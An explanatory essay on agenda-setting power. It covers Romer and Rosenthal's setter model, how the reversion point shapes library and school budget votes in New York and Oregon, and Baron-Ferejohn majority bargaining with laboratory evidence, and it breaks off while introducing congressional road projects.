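# Agenda-setting power: how those who propose options shape decisions that others approve

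## Proposing, approving and who really decides

Agenda-setting power is the influence a party has over a decision because it chooses the options, whether or not it has any right to choose among them. It arises wherever one party drafts and another accepts or refuses. A committee writes a bill and a legislature votes on it; managers propose an investment to their board; an official drafts an order for a minister to sign; an AI system writes code and an engineer approves it. Political scientists have studied this power mostly in legislatures and referendums, economists have studied it in firms, and psychologists have tested how the way options are presented affects what people pick. Work in all three fields suggests that the drafter can have much of the control over a decision that formally belongs to someone else. The amount of control depends on the arrangement, and often on details that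 look minor, such as what happens to a library's funding when the council rejects its budget.

### A library and its council

The director of a town library draws up a budget each year and sends a single figure to the town council. The council has five members, decides by simple majority, and can only accept or reject the figure. The director is the proposer, the party that drafts what comes up for decision, and the council is the approver, the party with the right to accept or reject it.

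The rights to propose, approve and amend are separate. Here the director can propose a budget and the council can approve it, but nobody can amend it, that is, change the figure before the vote. An approver that can only accept or reject works under a closed rule; one that can also amend works under an open rule. Suppose a councillor thinks $1.3 million is too much. Under an open rule, she can move to amend the figure to $1.1 million and see whether her colleagues agree. Under a closed rule, she has to weigh $1.3 million against the reversion point, which is whatever happens if the council says no. If only the director may send the council a budget, the director is an agenda setter, a proposer whom nobody else can bypass.

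New York has a real arrangement similar to this one, except that voters take the council's place. Under Section 259 of the New York Education Law, a school district must submit the library's appropriation to its voters "as proposed by the library board of trustees", in a resolution separate from the school budget. The New York State Education Department explains in *School Districts and Taxes For Public and Association Libraries* that the school board must put a properly submitted request on the ballot. So although the school board runs the election, it cannot reduce or withhold the library's request. If voters reject an increase, the library keeps the amount they last approved.

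### What open competition would produce

The usual benchmark for how much the director gains from being the only proposer is the budget the council would reach if anyone could propose one.

A person's ideal point is the outcome they like best. Suppose the five councillors' ideal points for the town's library spending are $0.8 million, $0.9 million, $1.0 million, $1.2 million and $1.5 million, and the director's is $1.6 million. Suppose also that their preferences are single-peaked, which *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) defines as preferring the closer of any two options on the same side of one's ideal point. The councillor who wants $1.2 million then prefers $1.3 million to $1.4 million, and $1.1 million to $1.0 million. She could prefer either $1.1 million or $1.4 million, because they are on opposite sides of her ideal point and she may mind a shabby library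 more than a high tax bill, or the reverse.

Not everyone's preferences are single-peaked. A councillor who thinks a half-funded library is a waste of money may want either a good one or none at all, so her satisfaction has two peaks. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, thought preferences over school budgets were likely to be single-peaked where families have few private schools to choose from. Where there are many, a parent might well rank a middling public school budget below both a generous one and a very small one.

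With single-peaked preferences, the councillor in the middle of the row is decisive. She is the median voter, and her ideal point is $1.0 million. If the council votes between $1.0 million and any higher budget, the three councillors who want $1.0 million or less all choose $1.0 million. If the alternative is lower, the three who want $1.0 million or more all choose $1.0 million. No other budget can therefore beat it in a straight vote. This is the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948.

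Open competition should also lead the council to the median's ideal point of $1.0 million. Miller points out that whatever other figure is proposed, a majority has a reason to put forward that point instead. If the councillors dislike overspending and underspending equally, the figure nearer to $1.0 million wins any vote between two. A motion for $1.3 million loses to one for $0.8 million, which loses to $1.1 million, which loses to $0.95 million. That loses to $1.0 million, and the process stops. The same reasoning underlies the familiar claim that two parties competing for votes drift towards the centre.

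When the number of voters is even, the theorem may give a small range of unbeaten budgets between the two middle ideal points instead of a single winner. A more serious limit concerns options that differ in more than one respect, for instance if the council also votes on how to divide the money between books and buildings. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that the median result does not carry over to that case. Their substitute, which requires extra conditions, is that no alternative can defeat the mean voter's favourite outcome if a winning side needs 64% of the votes.

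For the library, though, the limit that matters concerns where the proposals come from. Black (1948), in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making*, set this question aside: "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions". He took the motions as given and, according to Vlek's lecture slides *Duncan Black*, assumed that each was put to a vote against every other. The library director's budget is put to a vote only against the reversion point. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that when voters face such a take-it-or-leave-it budget, the median voter cannot hold out for her favourite figure, because nobody else can propose it. The council may therefore approve more than $1.0 million, by an amount that depends on how much it would dislike the result of a refusal.

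A proposer can have this influence without being devious. Romer and Rosenthal assumed a proposer who wants the largest budget that will pass, but they had in mind a school superintendent who may sincerely believe that more schooling is good for the town. They also saw some merit in letting one party control the agenda, because it always produces a decision and is less trouble for everyone. Competition among proposals can fail to settle on an outcome, even when voters' preferences over spending are single-peaked, if the existing situation is one of the options and differs from the proposals in more than cost.

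### Formal authority and real authority

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, offered a further reason why so many institutions separate proposing from approving. They divided a decision into four steps: proposing, ratifying, carrying out and monitoring. They argued that large organisations tend to give proposing and carrying out to one group, and ratifying and monitoring to another. Detailed knowledge is hard to pass on, so it makes sense to let those who have it make the proposals. But these people often do not bear the financial consequences, so it also makes sense to have somebody else check them. The library director knows which roof leaks and which subscriptions nobody uses, while the council answers to the taxpayers. On this account the split is a sensible safeguard, but it is still unclear how much protection the council's vote provides.

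Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The council has formal authority because no budget the director proposes takes effect without its vote. The director has real authority to the extent that the council passes whatever figure the director proposes, just as top executives in Aghion and Tirole's example often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

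### Four readings of a high approval rate

The voting record doesn't show how power is divided between the proposer and the approver. If the council has accepted nineteen of the director's last twenty budgets, one observer will conclude that it is a rubber stamp and another that the director is good at the job, but at least four different situations would produce that record.

The director may be proposing what the council's members would have chosen themselves. Proposers tend to favour this reading. *Voters approve 96% of school district budgets* (2026), from the New York State School Boards Association (NYSSBA), reported that voters passed 633 of 661 school budgets in May 2026. NYSSBA's executive director, Robert Schneider, attributed high approval rates to voters valuing public education and recognising that school boards take their responsibilities seriously. He may be right, but NYSSBA's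 figures show that approval also varies with the kind of budget and the rule it faces. Of the budgets within the state's cap on property tax increases, which needed a simple majority, 98% passed. Of those that exceeded the cap, which needed 60% of the vote, about 66% passed. The second group both faced a higher threshold and asked for more tax, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

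The proposer may instead be exploiting the approver's weak alternatives. When New York voters reject a school budget, the board may resubmit it or propose a new one. Belmont (2026), writing for the teachers' union NYSUT, reports that 29 districts returned to voters with updated proposals in June 2026 and that 82% of these passed. If voters refuse again, the board adopts a final budget without their approval and, under the state law published by the New York State Senate, levies a tax for teachers' salaries and other ordinary expenses. Some voters may have approved the budget in May because they disliked that prospect more. Library votes raise the same difficulty. Residents of Troy, New York, approved a 30% increase for their library by 1,074 votes to 309, according to the early count in *Voters Approve a 30% Increase for the Troy Public Library* by EveryLibrary, which had supported the library's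 campaign. The result suggests that most of those voting preferred the increase to the consequences of refusing it, but they were not offered a smaller increase, such as 15%.

A third possibility is that the proposer anticipates objections and trims the proposal before the approver decides on it. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which rules on government applications for surveillance, made this point about its own very high approval figures in its *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*. The figures cover only final applications, so they leave out the many that the government altered or withheld beforehand, often after learning that a judge would not approve them. When the court began to count changes, it found that 24.4% of the matters submitted between July and September 2013 had ended with substantive changes to the government's information or to the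 powers granted. This is evidence that the court's scrutiny had some effect, but not that it was sufficient.

Anticipation is hard to detect because a strong approver and an absent one can leave the same visible record. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) described this problem for Congress and the regulatory agencies it oversees. Critics took the rarity of hearings and investigations as a sign that the agencies did as they pleased. Weingast and Moran replied that hearings would be just as rare if the agencies obeyed out of fear of the "club behind the door". To separate the two accounts, they studied the caseload of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, from 1964 to 1976. When the senators on its oversight subcommittee were more liberal, as measured by an advocacy group's ratings, the FTC brought a larger share of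 its cases under a newer consumer lending law and a smaller share under an old law protecting small businesses. An agency that ignored its overseers would have had little reason to follow them in this way, although the agency and the senators might both have been following public opinion, and Weingast and Moran acknowledged that one agency does not settle the general question. The same test works for the library. If an election replaces two generous councillors with thrifty ones and the director's next figure falls, the director is probably paying attention to the council, even if the council has never voted no.

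Lastly, the approver may not be reading the proposals. Aghion and Tirole observe that a superior with too many matters to look into will endorse many projects that do not suit her. However, a high approval rate is again poor evidence that this is happening. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, studied the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. Management presented a single option in 99% of the issues discussed, and the boards disagreed with the chief executive only 2.5% of the time. But the boards asked for further information or an update on 8% of the issues and took an initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 63% of the meetings, they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's position in a vote. These boards were doing more than their approval rate suggests,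 although minutes cannot show how carefully directors read their papers.

The four situations can overlap. A director who wants $1.6 million may cut the request to the largest sum that three councillors will pass. The director is then both anticipating the councillors' objections and exploiting their weak alternatives.

### The questions to ask

Anyone who wants to know how much the library director decides therefore has to look beyond the votes, and nine questions help with this. The first three can be answered largely from the town's rules, while most of the others require examining what the director knows, writes and leaves out.

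1. What follows a refusal? A council that would have to close the library will accept budgets that it would reject if last year's sum simply continued.
2. How many must agree? With five councillors and a simple majority, the director needs three votes and may have some choice about which three.
3. Who orders the votes? This arises once the council votes on several items or several versions, and the last comparison may not include the option that most members wanted.
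4. What does the proposer never propose? If the director is attached to a little-used branch, its closure may not appear in any budget.
5. Who knows more, the proposer or the approver? The councillors may be unable to tell whether the roof needs replacing.
6. What evidence does the proposer show? The director can commission a survey of library users, or of all residents, and decide which results to attach.
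7. How does the proposer lay out the options? The same increase can appear as 30% or as a few dollars per household.
8. Who writes the text? A budget comes with definitions and conditions, and the council approves those along with the figure.
9. Can anyone else propose? If a councillor or a residents' group could submit a second budget, the director's figure would have to compete with it.

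## What happens if the approver says no

How far the director can push the budget above the median councillor's figure depends on what happens if the council refuses. Romer and Rosenthal calculated this amount in their setter model, which they presented in a 1978 article and extended in 1979 to include uncertain turnout. The basic version needs three numbers: the budget the approver wants, the budget the proposer wants, and the reversion point, which is the budget that takes effect after a refusal.

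### The largest budget that passes

Suppose the median councillor's ideal library budget is $1 million, the director's is $1.6 million, and a refusal leaves the library with $900,000. If the median councillor minds overspending and underspending equally, she will vote for any budget at least as close to $1 million as $900,000 is. Her acceptance set is therefore every budget from $900,000 to $1.1 million. The director's best available request is $1.1 million, the top of that range.

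More generally, let the approver's ideal point be m and the reversion point be q, with q lower than m. A budget of 2m − q is as far above m as q is below it, so the acceptance set runs from q to 2m − q. A proposer who wants more than m asks for 2m − q or its own ideal point, whichever is smaller. This assumes that an indifferent approver votes yes. If she votes no, the proposer asks for a dollar less. The councillors who want 120 and 150 will also vote for anything above q that the median councillor accepts, so the director has three votes.

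| Budget after a refusal (q) | Median councillor accepts | Director proposes | Final budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 to 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 60 | 60 to 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 30 | 30 to 170 | 160 | 160 |
| 0 | 0 to 200 | 160 | 160 |
| 120 | 80 to 120 | no change | 120 |

When q is 60, the median councillor ends up with 140, which she likes exactly as much as the 60 she would have had after a refusal. Her vote protects her from any outcome she likes less than 60, but the director gets all the benefit of the agreement.

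When q is 120, it lies between the two ideal points. The median councillor would accept a cut but no increase, while the director wants an increase and has no reason to propose a cut. The budget therefore stays at 120, although a majority would prefer 100. As the only proposer, the director can no longer raise spending but can still prevent the council from reducing it.

### Why a worse reversion point helps the proposer

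From the first row of the table to the second, the reversion point falls by 30 and the approved budget rises by 30. Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this pattern that most voters may be better off if the setter can raise some tax without their consent than if it needs their consent for every dollar, a result they called "seemingly perverse." If the council lets the library have 90 without a vote, the budget ends up at 110, but if the council insists on approving the whole sum, so that a refusal means no library, the budget ends up at 160.

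They illustrated the point with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge and must demolish it first. The worse the old bridge, the more money a majority of the three voters will approve for its replacement. Standard cost-benefit analysis would not produce that result, because once a new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can pass a project so expensive that all three voters would prefer a cheaper one. The example also shows where the simple arithmetic can fail. The three voters' satisfaction falls at different rates as spending rises, so the voter who determines how much the department can spend is not always the one whose preferred spending level is in the middle.

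In 1976 a bill in the US Congress proposed to review federal programmes from zero at least every five years, to eliminate wasteful ones. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this kind of zero-base budgeting could have the opposite effect on programmes that most legislators want to keep. An agency that controls its own budget proposal could threaten legislators with losing the programme. They thought the danger would be greatest if congressional committees, swamped with reviews, stopped examining the requests closely.

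### Oregon's school votes

Oregon's school districts offered an unusually good test of whether the reversion point affects spending. Under a rule dating from 1916, a district could levy property tax up to a limit without asking its voters, and this limit was its reversion point. It was based on what the district had spent in 1916, plus 6% growth a year. Any levy above it needed a majority vote. Reversion points therefore varied widely between districts for reasons that had little to do with their current budgets, and in many districts they were zero. If competition among proposals drove spending to the median voter's ideal point, these differences should not have affected spending.

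In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. They allowed for a threshold in the reversion budget, the amount a district can spend if voters refuse its proposal, below which the district could not open its schools. They reasoned that once a refusal means closure, an even lower reversion budget adds nothing to the threat. They estimated the threshold at $211 per student, when the average first request that year was $957. Districts just below the threshold proposed about 14% more than districts just above it.

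Voters also seem to have misjudged the reversion point. Schools received state aid, on average $229 per student, whether or not the local levy passed. Ladha and colleagues found that voters acted as if this money did not exist. An extra dollar of aid led to an extra dollar of spending and no cut in local taxes, and aid raised proposed spending by about 30%. Voters who overlooked the aid would also have thought their schools were closer to closing than they were, since nearly every district was above the threshold once aid was counted. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred what voters knew from spending patterns and did not ask them.

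The voting record fits the simplest version of the model less well. A superintendent who knew exactly what voters would accept would ask for that amount and never lose. But only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first vote. Another 25 passed one at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. Superintendents were evidently guessing, and a wrong guess could defeat the budget. The researchers estimated that asking for $50 per student too much lowered the yes vote in a typical district from 53.5% to 44.6%.

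Most superintendents who lost the first vote asked for about as much the second time. Of the 42 districts where this happened, 16 submitted the same figure, 3 asked for slightly more, and only 10 cut their request by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suggested that turnout may explain why these requests eventually passed. They cited a Michigan district where an identical budget won the second time, apparently because more women with school-age children voted. Some people may also have changed their votes as the schools came closer to closing.

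The threat could fail, however. Verne Duncan, Oregon's superintendent of schools, recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Threaten District Closures* (1985) that districts had always been able to say "if you don't vote for the levy, we're going to close the schools". Then a recession hit the timber towns. In Sandy, voters refused three requests in 1985. The school board trimmed its budget and warned that the schools would close if a fourth request failed. The fourth lost by 35 votes, the schools closed three days later, and the board scheduled another vote on the same figure. By one estimate, three-quarters of Oregon's voters no longer had children in school, so the reversion point, closed schools, may have looked less terrible to them than to the board.

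After several school closures, Oregon voters approved a "safety net" in May 1987 with 55.5% in favour, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)*. The amendment, reproduced in 50 Constitutions' *Section 11a*, let a district levy as much for operating costs as it had in the preceding year without a new vote. If voters rejected a larger budget, schools could stay open on the previous year's levy. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) compared spending decisions before and after the change. They found that from 1987 to 1990 the safety net sharply limited districts' ability to win large budgets by using the reversion point as a threat. This is stronger evidence for the model than the 1971 figures alone, because the rule changed while the state's system of school votes otherwise stayed in place.

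Some proposers press their advantage harder than others. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, examined 544 New York school districts, 142 of which lost their first budget vote in 1975–76. Large districts behaved more like the budget-maximising bureaus that the economist William Niskanen described, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. Size is only a rough measure of a superintendent's ambitions, since large districts may also have more varied voters.

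Newer work looks at borrowing for school buildings, where the district keeps the buildings it has if voters reject a bond. In *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025) collected 7,511 bond votes from eight US states between 1995 and 2017 and used the ballot texts to classify what each bond would pay for. Their estimates suggest that voters prefer more classroom space, while districts prefer upgrades such as athletic facilities. So a district may use its control of the agenda to shape what a project includes as well as its size.

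Still, voters do not always lose when a proposer gets more through. In 2000 California lowered the vote share a school bond needs to pass from two-thirds to 55%. Biasi and colleagues estimate that without this change the state's districts would have invested substantially less and student achievement would have grown 19% less, with little difference in house prices. These figures come from a simulation, but they are a reason to check what the extra money bought before calling it waste.

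### When the proposer has to guess

The approver has some protection when the proposer is unsure what she will accept. Suppose a refusal leaves the library with 60, and the director does not know whether the median councillor's ideal budget is 100 or 130. If it is 100, she will accept at most 140. If it is 130, she will accept the director's full 160. The director can safely request 140, but asking for more risks a refusal.

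The director can also offer a choice between 100 and 160. A councillor who wants 100 picks 100. A councillor who wants 130 is equally far from both, but the director can get her to pick 160 by making the smaller option slightly less than 100. Compared with asking for 140, offering the choice yields about 40 less if the councillor wants 100 and 20 more if she wants 130. A director who cares only about the average result should offer it if the chance that the councillor wants 130 is more than two in three.

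*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) shows when such menus are best for the proposer. If the approver's ideal point is more likely to be near the reversion point than near the proposer's ideal point, the proposer does best to let the approver choose any figure between the two. The approver then often gets exactly what she wants, even though she could not propose anything. If the proposer cares only about the average outcome and thinks the approver's ideal point is more likely to be near its own, it should offer only its own ideal point. In intermediate cases, the best menu is often a range with a floor, such as "any budget from 120 to 160".

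A proposer who expects the approver to agree fears a veto less and so offers a narrower menu with a higher minimum, as Kartik and colleagues show, whereas a proposer who dislikes risk lowers the minimum. So councillors who announce how far they would go to avoid closing the library give away the uncertainty that protects them.

A proposer who knows the approver's limit has no reason to offer a lower option as well. If the director knows that 110 will pass, adding 100 to the ballot only lets the council choose 100 instead. *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2014) uses Oregon votes from 1980 to 1983 to test the prediction that districts would make one proposal instead of two when they had the option.

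Oregon's legislature had tried to impose a choice in 1979 by splitting levy requests into an "A" levy, which covered a base year's operating costs plus some growth, and a "B" levy for anything more. Passing A alone was usually enough to keep schools open. According to the Oregon Legislative Revenue Office's *School Finance Proposals Designed to Avert School Closures* (1985), property tax levies nevertheless rose by 17.5% in 1980 and 20.5% in 1981. The state was also paying part of homeowners' bills on A levies but not on B levies, so these increases are weak evidence of the effect of the choice itself.

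If the director can make another proposal after a refusal, the approver has another reason to refuse. Suppose the director asks for 160 and plans to drop to 140 if that fails. A councillor who wants 130 prefers 140 to 160, so she refuses 160 and waits. When delay does little harm, the director can do no better by starting high and coming down than by asking for 140 at the start.

In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) found that the proposer can get round this with a strategy they call leapfrogging. The director first asks for slightly less than 100. A councillor who wants 100 accepts at once, while one who wants 130 refuses because she expects the next request to be 160, which she likes about as much. The director learns from her refusal that she wants 130, and can then ask for 160 and hold to it because there is no longer any chance that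 she wants 100 and needs a lower offer. The result is roughly the same as with the menu.

This depends on both sides expecting that pattern. Ali and colleagues also describe an outcome in which the proposer starts high but compromises quickly, and the approver gets roughly what she most wants, unless what she wants is extreme. In some settings, the proposer would then do better with only one chance to propose. The Oregon districts of 1971 fit neither account well, since most of them resubmitted nearly the same request.

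### Finding the real reversion point

An approver should start with the formal rule for what follows a refusal, but that rule may not describe what would happen. In Oregon, a refusal often led to another vote. According to the Oregon Legislative Revenue Office, state law even let a district facing closure hold an extra election outside the usual dates, as long as it asked for no more than voters had last rejected. An approver should therefore work out what would follow a refusal the next day, in a month and in a year, including whether the proposer could return and with what proposal.

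The approver should also count every resource that would remain after a refusal. For the library, that includes grants, reserves and fees as well as the town's appropriation. The Oregon voters overlooked state aid, and a proposer may have little interest in correcting such a mistake. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) analyses the case in which only the setter knows for certain what a refusal would bring, so voters have to treat the proposal itself as a clue. A more direct remedy is to have someone other than the director, such as the town's finance officer, explain what would happen after a refusal.

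Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the law sets the reversion point and the setter cannot change it, but this may not hold in practice. For example, a director who submits the budget a week before the library's lease expires makes the consequences of a refusal worse without changing any rule.

A budget proposal is concerning if the argument for it is mostly about what will go wrong without it, or if the proposer keeps bringing back the same figure after it is voted down. It is also concerning if none of the councillors can say how much money the library would have if they refused.

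### Choosing a reversion rule

In the model, the best reversion point for the council is the median's ideal budget, because no higher request could then pass. But the people who write the rules rarely know that figure, and it changes with elections, so in practice they choose among simpler rules.

Under a rule that reverts to last year's level, the council can refuse an increase without closing anything, and everyone can look up the figure. Oregon's experience after 1987 suggests that this weakens the proposer's threat considerably. But it can also preserve earlier excesses. Once the director wins 110, that becomes the next reversion point, and the director will not propose returning to 100. Inflation may gradually undo the increase, but it will also erode budgets that were already too small. The choice of base year can also be arbitrary. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding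 reform* reported in September 1987 that Gresham and Oregon City had used supplementary funds to lower their levies a year earlier, before the safety net existed, and were hit especially hard when new levies failed. Districts that see this happen will be reluctant to ask for less. That autumn, 37 of the state's 304 districts were relying on the safety net, which critics called a "safety noose", and Hillsboro cut 50 teachers and stopped funding sports.

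Automatic continuation goes further and lets the sum rise with costs, so that a refusal does not shrink the service. This suits services that are expensive to interrupt or need long planning, but spending can grow for years without anyone's consent. Oregon's voters repeatedly rejected such plans. In 1977 they voted by more than two to one against allowing the previous year's levy plus 6% after two failed votes. A later measure would have given 100 districts up-to-date tax bases, with increases of up to 6% a year without a vote (Education Week, 1989). It failed with 41% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*. The Revenue Office attributed resistance to earlier proposals partly to fears of losing local control. In Sandy, one mother told the Los Angeles Times that voting the levy down was the only way parents could object to what schools taught.

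A sunset rule ends a programme unless the approver renews it. Its main advantage is that the approver can end an unwanted programme without the proposer's cooperation. Suppose the library runs a branch at a cost of 50, and the median councillor thinks it deserves 10. If a refusal keeps funding at last year's level, the director proposes no cut and the branch keeps its 50. If a refusal closes the branch, the most the director can get is 20. The same rule applied to the whole library would give the director 160. Sunset therefore makes sense for programmes the approver could bear to lose. For important spending that the approver would not let lapse, Romer and Rosenthal recommended a reversion point above zero as long as the agencies control the proposals.

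## How a proposer wins enough votes among several approvers

When the library director asks for a single figure, the median councillor's limit determines how much can pass. A proposer has more freedom if the proposal also says who gets what, because the proposer can then choose which approvers to satisfy. Suppose the council has $1 million for building repairs and must divide it among five wards, each with one councillor. A councillor who proposes a division needs two votes besides her own, and she can seek them from the two colleagues who would accept the least money for their wards. How little she can offer depends on what people will refuse. Economists have studied this most simply with a single approver.

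### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a fixed sum with a responder. Each gets the proposed share if the responder accepts and nothing if she refuses, so the reversion point is zero. A responder who cares only about money should accept even one cent, so the proposer should be able to keep almost everything.

Experiments have found otherwise. Reviewing them in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) report that responders consistently refuse offers below 30–40% of the sum and that proposers typically offer around 40%. The pattern also holds for much larger sums. Proposers seem to offer this much mostly because they expect a low offer to be refused, rather than out of generosity, since offers drop sharply in versions where the responder cannot refuse.

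A sole approver who would rather get nothing than accept an unfair offer is better protected than one who cares only about money. Under majority rule she loses some of this protection, because the proposer can seek another approver's vote instead.

### Dividing a sum by majority vote

Baron and Ferejohn modelled this situation in *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989). An odd number of members, n, must divide a fixed sum. A lottery gives each member an equal chance of being picked to propose a division, and the members vote on the proposal immediately, with no amendments allowed (a closed rule). If a majority accepts, the game ends. If not, the lottery picks again, but the delay makes the money worth less to the members, perhaps because some of them may lose their seats in the meantime. Each round of delay multiplies the money's value by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.8, $1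 million agreed one round late is worth $800,000.

The price of a vote follows from what a member can expect if the proposal fails. Before any lottery, all members have the same prospects, and the next proposal will share out the whole sum, so each expects 1/n of it on average. A round's delay reduces this to δ/n. A member who cares only about her own money accepts δ/n or more and refuses anything less. The proposer needs (n + 1)/2 votes and already has one, so she pays δ/n to (n − 1)/2 partners, gives the rest nothing, and keeps

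1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n).

If members value money later as much as money now (δ = 1), the proposer keeps 2/3 of the sum in a group of three and 3/5 in a group of five. In the five-member council, the proposer's ward gets $600,000, two others get $200,000 each, and two get nothing.

A councillor will settle for $200,000, even though waiting costs her nothing, because she might be left out of the next deal. If she refuses, she has a one in five chance of proposing next and getting $600,000, which is worth $120,000 on average. She also has a two in five chance of being somebody's partner again and getting $200,000, which is worth $80,000 on average. In the remaining two cases in five she gets nothing. Refusing is therefore worth $200,000 on average, exactly what she has been offered.

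The model assumes that members ignore what happened in earlier rounds. If they can instead punish past behavior, for example by shutting out anyone who has made a greedy proposal, almost any division can be stable as long as members are patient. Baron and Ferejohn set such strategies aside as too complicated, but the experiments below suggest that people use them.

### What amendments change

Under Baron and Ferejohn's open rule, the lottery picks another member after each proposal, who can either send it to a vote or offer an amendment. With five members and δ = 0.8, the proposer in the model keeps 52%, compared with 68% when amendments aren't allowed, and her two partners get 24% each instead of 16%. Partners can demand more because a member left out of a later proposal might get to amend it. The member picked also has a one in two chance of being someone who would get nothing and therefore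 amends the proposal, which causes delay.

*Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (Britz and Gersbach, 2026) corrects Baron and Ferejohn's assumption that anyone who would amend a proposal would also vote against it. A member may want a larger share but still vote yes if the alternative is to start again. A proposer can therefore give a few members enough to second the proposal and others only enough to vote for it. In groups of up to seven patient members, this makes little difference. With 51 patient members, Britz and Gersbach calculate that the proposer keeps 27% of the total, compared with 51% under a closed rule. Seven members get about 5% each, 18 get about 2% each, and 25 get nothing. Since only seven of the other 50 would second the proposal, agreement takes six extra rounds on average.

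How much this matters depends on how much value the sum loses through waiting. When δ is 0.5, delays under the open rule destroy two-thirds of its value, and even the members who are not proposing can expect slightly less than under the closed rule.

### What happens in the laboratory

Frechette and colleagues tested both rules on students at two universities in Pittsburgh. Groups of five divided $25 by majority vote, and each refusal or amendment cut the money by a fifth. Everyone wrote down a proposal, and a die roll determined which one counted. Most groups did this 15 times, with new identity numbers each time so that nobody could build up a reputation.

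The model predicts that proposers will keep $17 under the closed rule and $13 under the open rule. Closed-rule proposers started with nearly equal shares, but by the last five rounds they were asking for $9 to $10 on average, and 65% of their proposals left two members with almost nothing. Open-rule proposers asked for $6 to $7, and only 4% of their late proposals left out two members. Since most members had little reason to amend, about three-quarters of open-rule proposals passed at once, compared with the predicted half. Amendments did make the division more equal, and they caused less delay than the theory suggests.

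Other experiments have given mixed results. In *Experiments in Majoritarian Bargaining*, Diermeier and Morton (2005) gave three members different numbers of votes and different chances of proposing. Nobody received any money if five rounds passed without agreement. According to Frechette and colleagues, Diermeier and Morton found no proposer advantage, even when the members had 34, 33 and 32 of the 99 votes. Shares were roughly proportional to votes or more equal. Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2005) also varied the votes in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol, and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, but their results fit Baron and Ferejohn's model better than proportional sharing. Diermeier and Morton's experiment had only 36 participants, so it carries less weight than the wider literature.

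*The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2020) combines data from comparable majority-rule experiments published up to 2018. The table gives the average share that proposers asked for in the first round, once they had played at least five games.

| Members | δ | Equal share | Predicted | Observed | Observed when members could exchange messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
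| 3 | 1 | 33% | 67% | 52% | 61% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 83% | 50% | not tested |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 60% | 40% | not tested |
| 5 | 0.8 | 20% | 68% | 42% | 56% |

Proposers asked for well over an equal share in every case, but for less than the model predicts. When members had more to lose from delay, they should have accepted smaller shares, yet proposers in groups of three asked for about half regardless. The model's other predictions held up better. In 62% of proposals, only as many members as the vote required got a meaningful share, and 85% of first proposals passed.

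The last column shows how much talking helps the proposer. The figure for groups of five comes from Agranov and Tergiman (2014), who let members send each other written messages before anyone proposed. When Baranski and Kagel (2015) allowed messages in groups of three, voters used them to lobby for each other's exclusion rather than to band together against a greedy proposer. Members who compete to be the proposer's partner reveal how little they would accept.

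### Why proposers don't take more

Fairness is part of the explanation, but members cared mainly about fairness to themselves. In Frechette and colleagues' experiment, members always refused less than $4 and almost always accepted $5 or more, an equal share of the $25. They did so under both rules, although in the model a vote costs $4 under the closed rule and $6 under the open one. Members seem to have used the equal share as a rule of thumb instead of calculating what a refusal was worth. They showed little concern for colleagues who got nothing. Baranski and Morton's larger sample suggests some resentment of the proposer, since members in groups of three and five were less likely to vote yes the more the proposer kept, even when their own share was the same.

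Closed-rule proposers could have kept $15 even if partners refused anything below $5, but they asked for much less. To see whether they only needed practice, Frechette and colleagues ran 25 elections instead of 15 and added a graduate student who followed a program of increasingly greedy proposals. By the last three elections, proposers were asking for an average of $12.05. The graduate student three times proposed keeping $15 and giving two partners $5 each, and the proposal passed each time, but no other participant tried it. When the graduate student offered partners $4 or $4.50, close to the model's prediction, every partner voted no. Experience therefore closes some of the gap between what proposers ask for and what the model predicts, but probably not all of it.

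Fear of refusal may explain much of the rest, because a failed proposer loses more than the model allows for. Baranski and Morton found strong evidence that members who had voted against a proposal later punished its proposer, and moderate evidence that they also punished its supporters. In the published article, Baranski and Morton (2021) suggest that proposers who foresee this may ask for less. In *Majoritarian Bargaining over Budgetary Divisions and Policy* (Baranski, Haas and Morton, 2020), groups of three decided both how to share $10 and which political group should get a donation, losing the $10 if the proposal was refused. Proposers gave their partners more money than the theory predicts, but this caution did little to raise acceptance. Members did accept less money when the donation went to the group they favoured, so a proposer can also win votes through policy.

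### Roads and ministries

Experienced politicians bargaining over real money might behave differently from students. Knight (2004), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, studied road and transport projects that the US House of Representatives assigned to particular districts, worth $5 billion in 1991 and $8 billion in 1998. The House transportation committee drew up the list, and the rest of the House could propose few amendments and could not propose a rival list.

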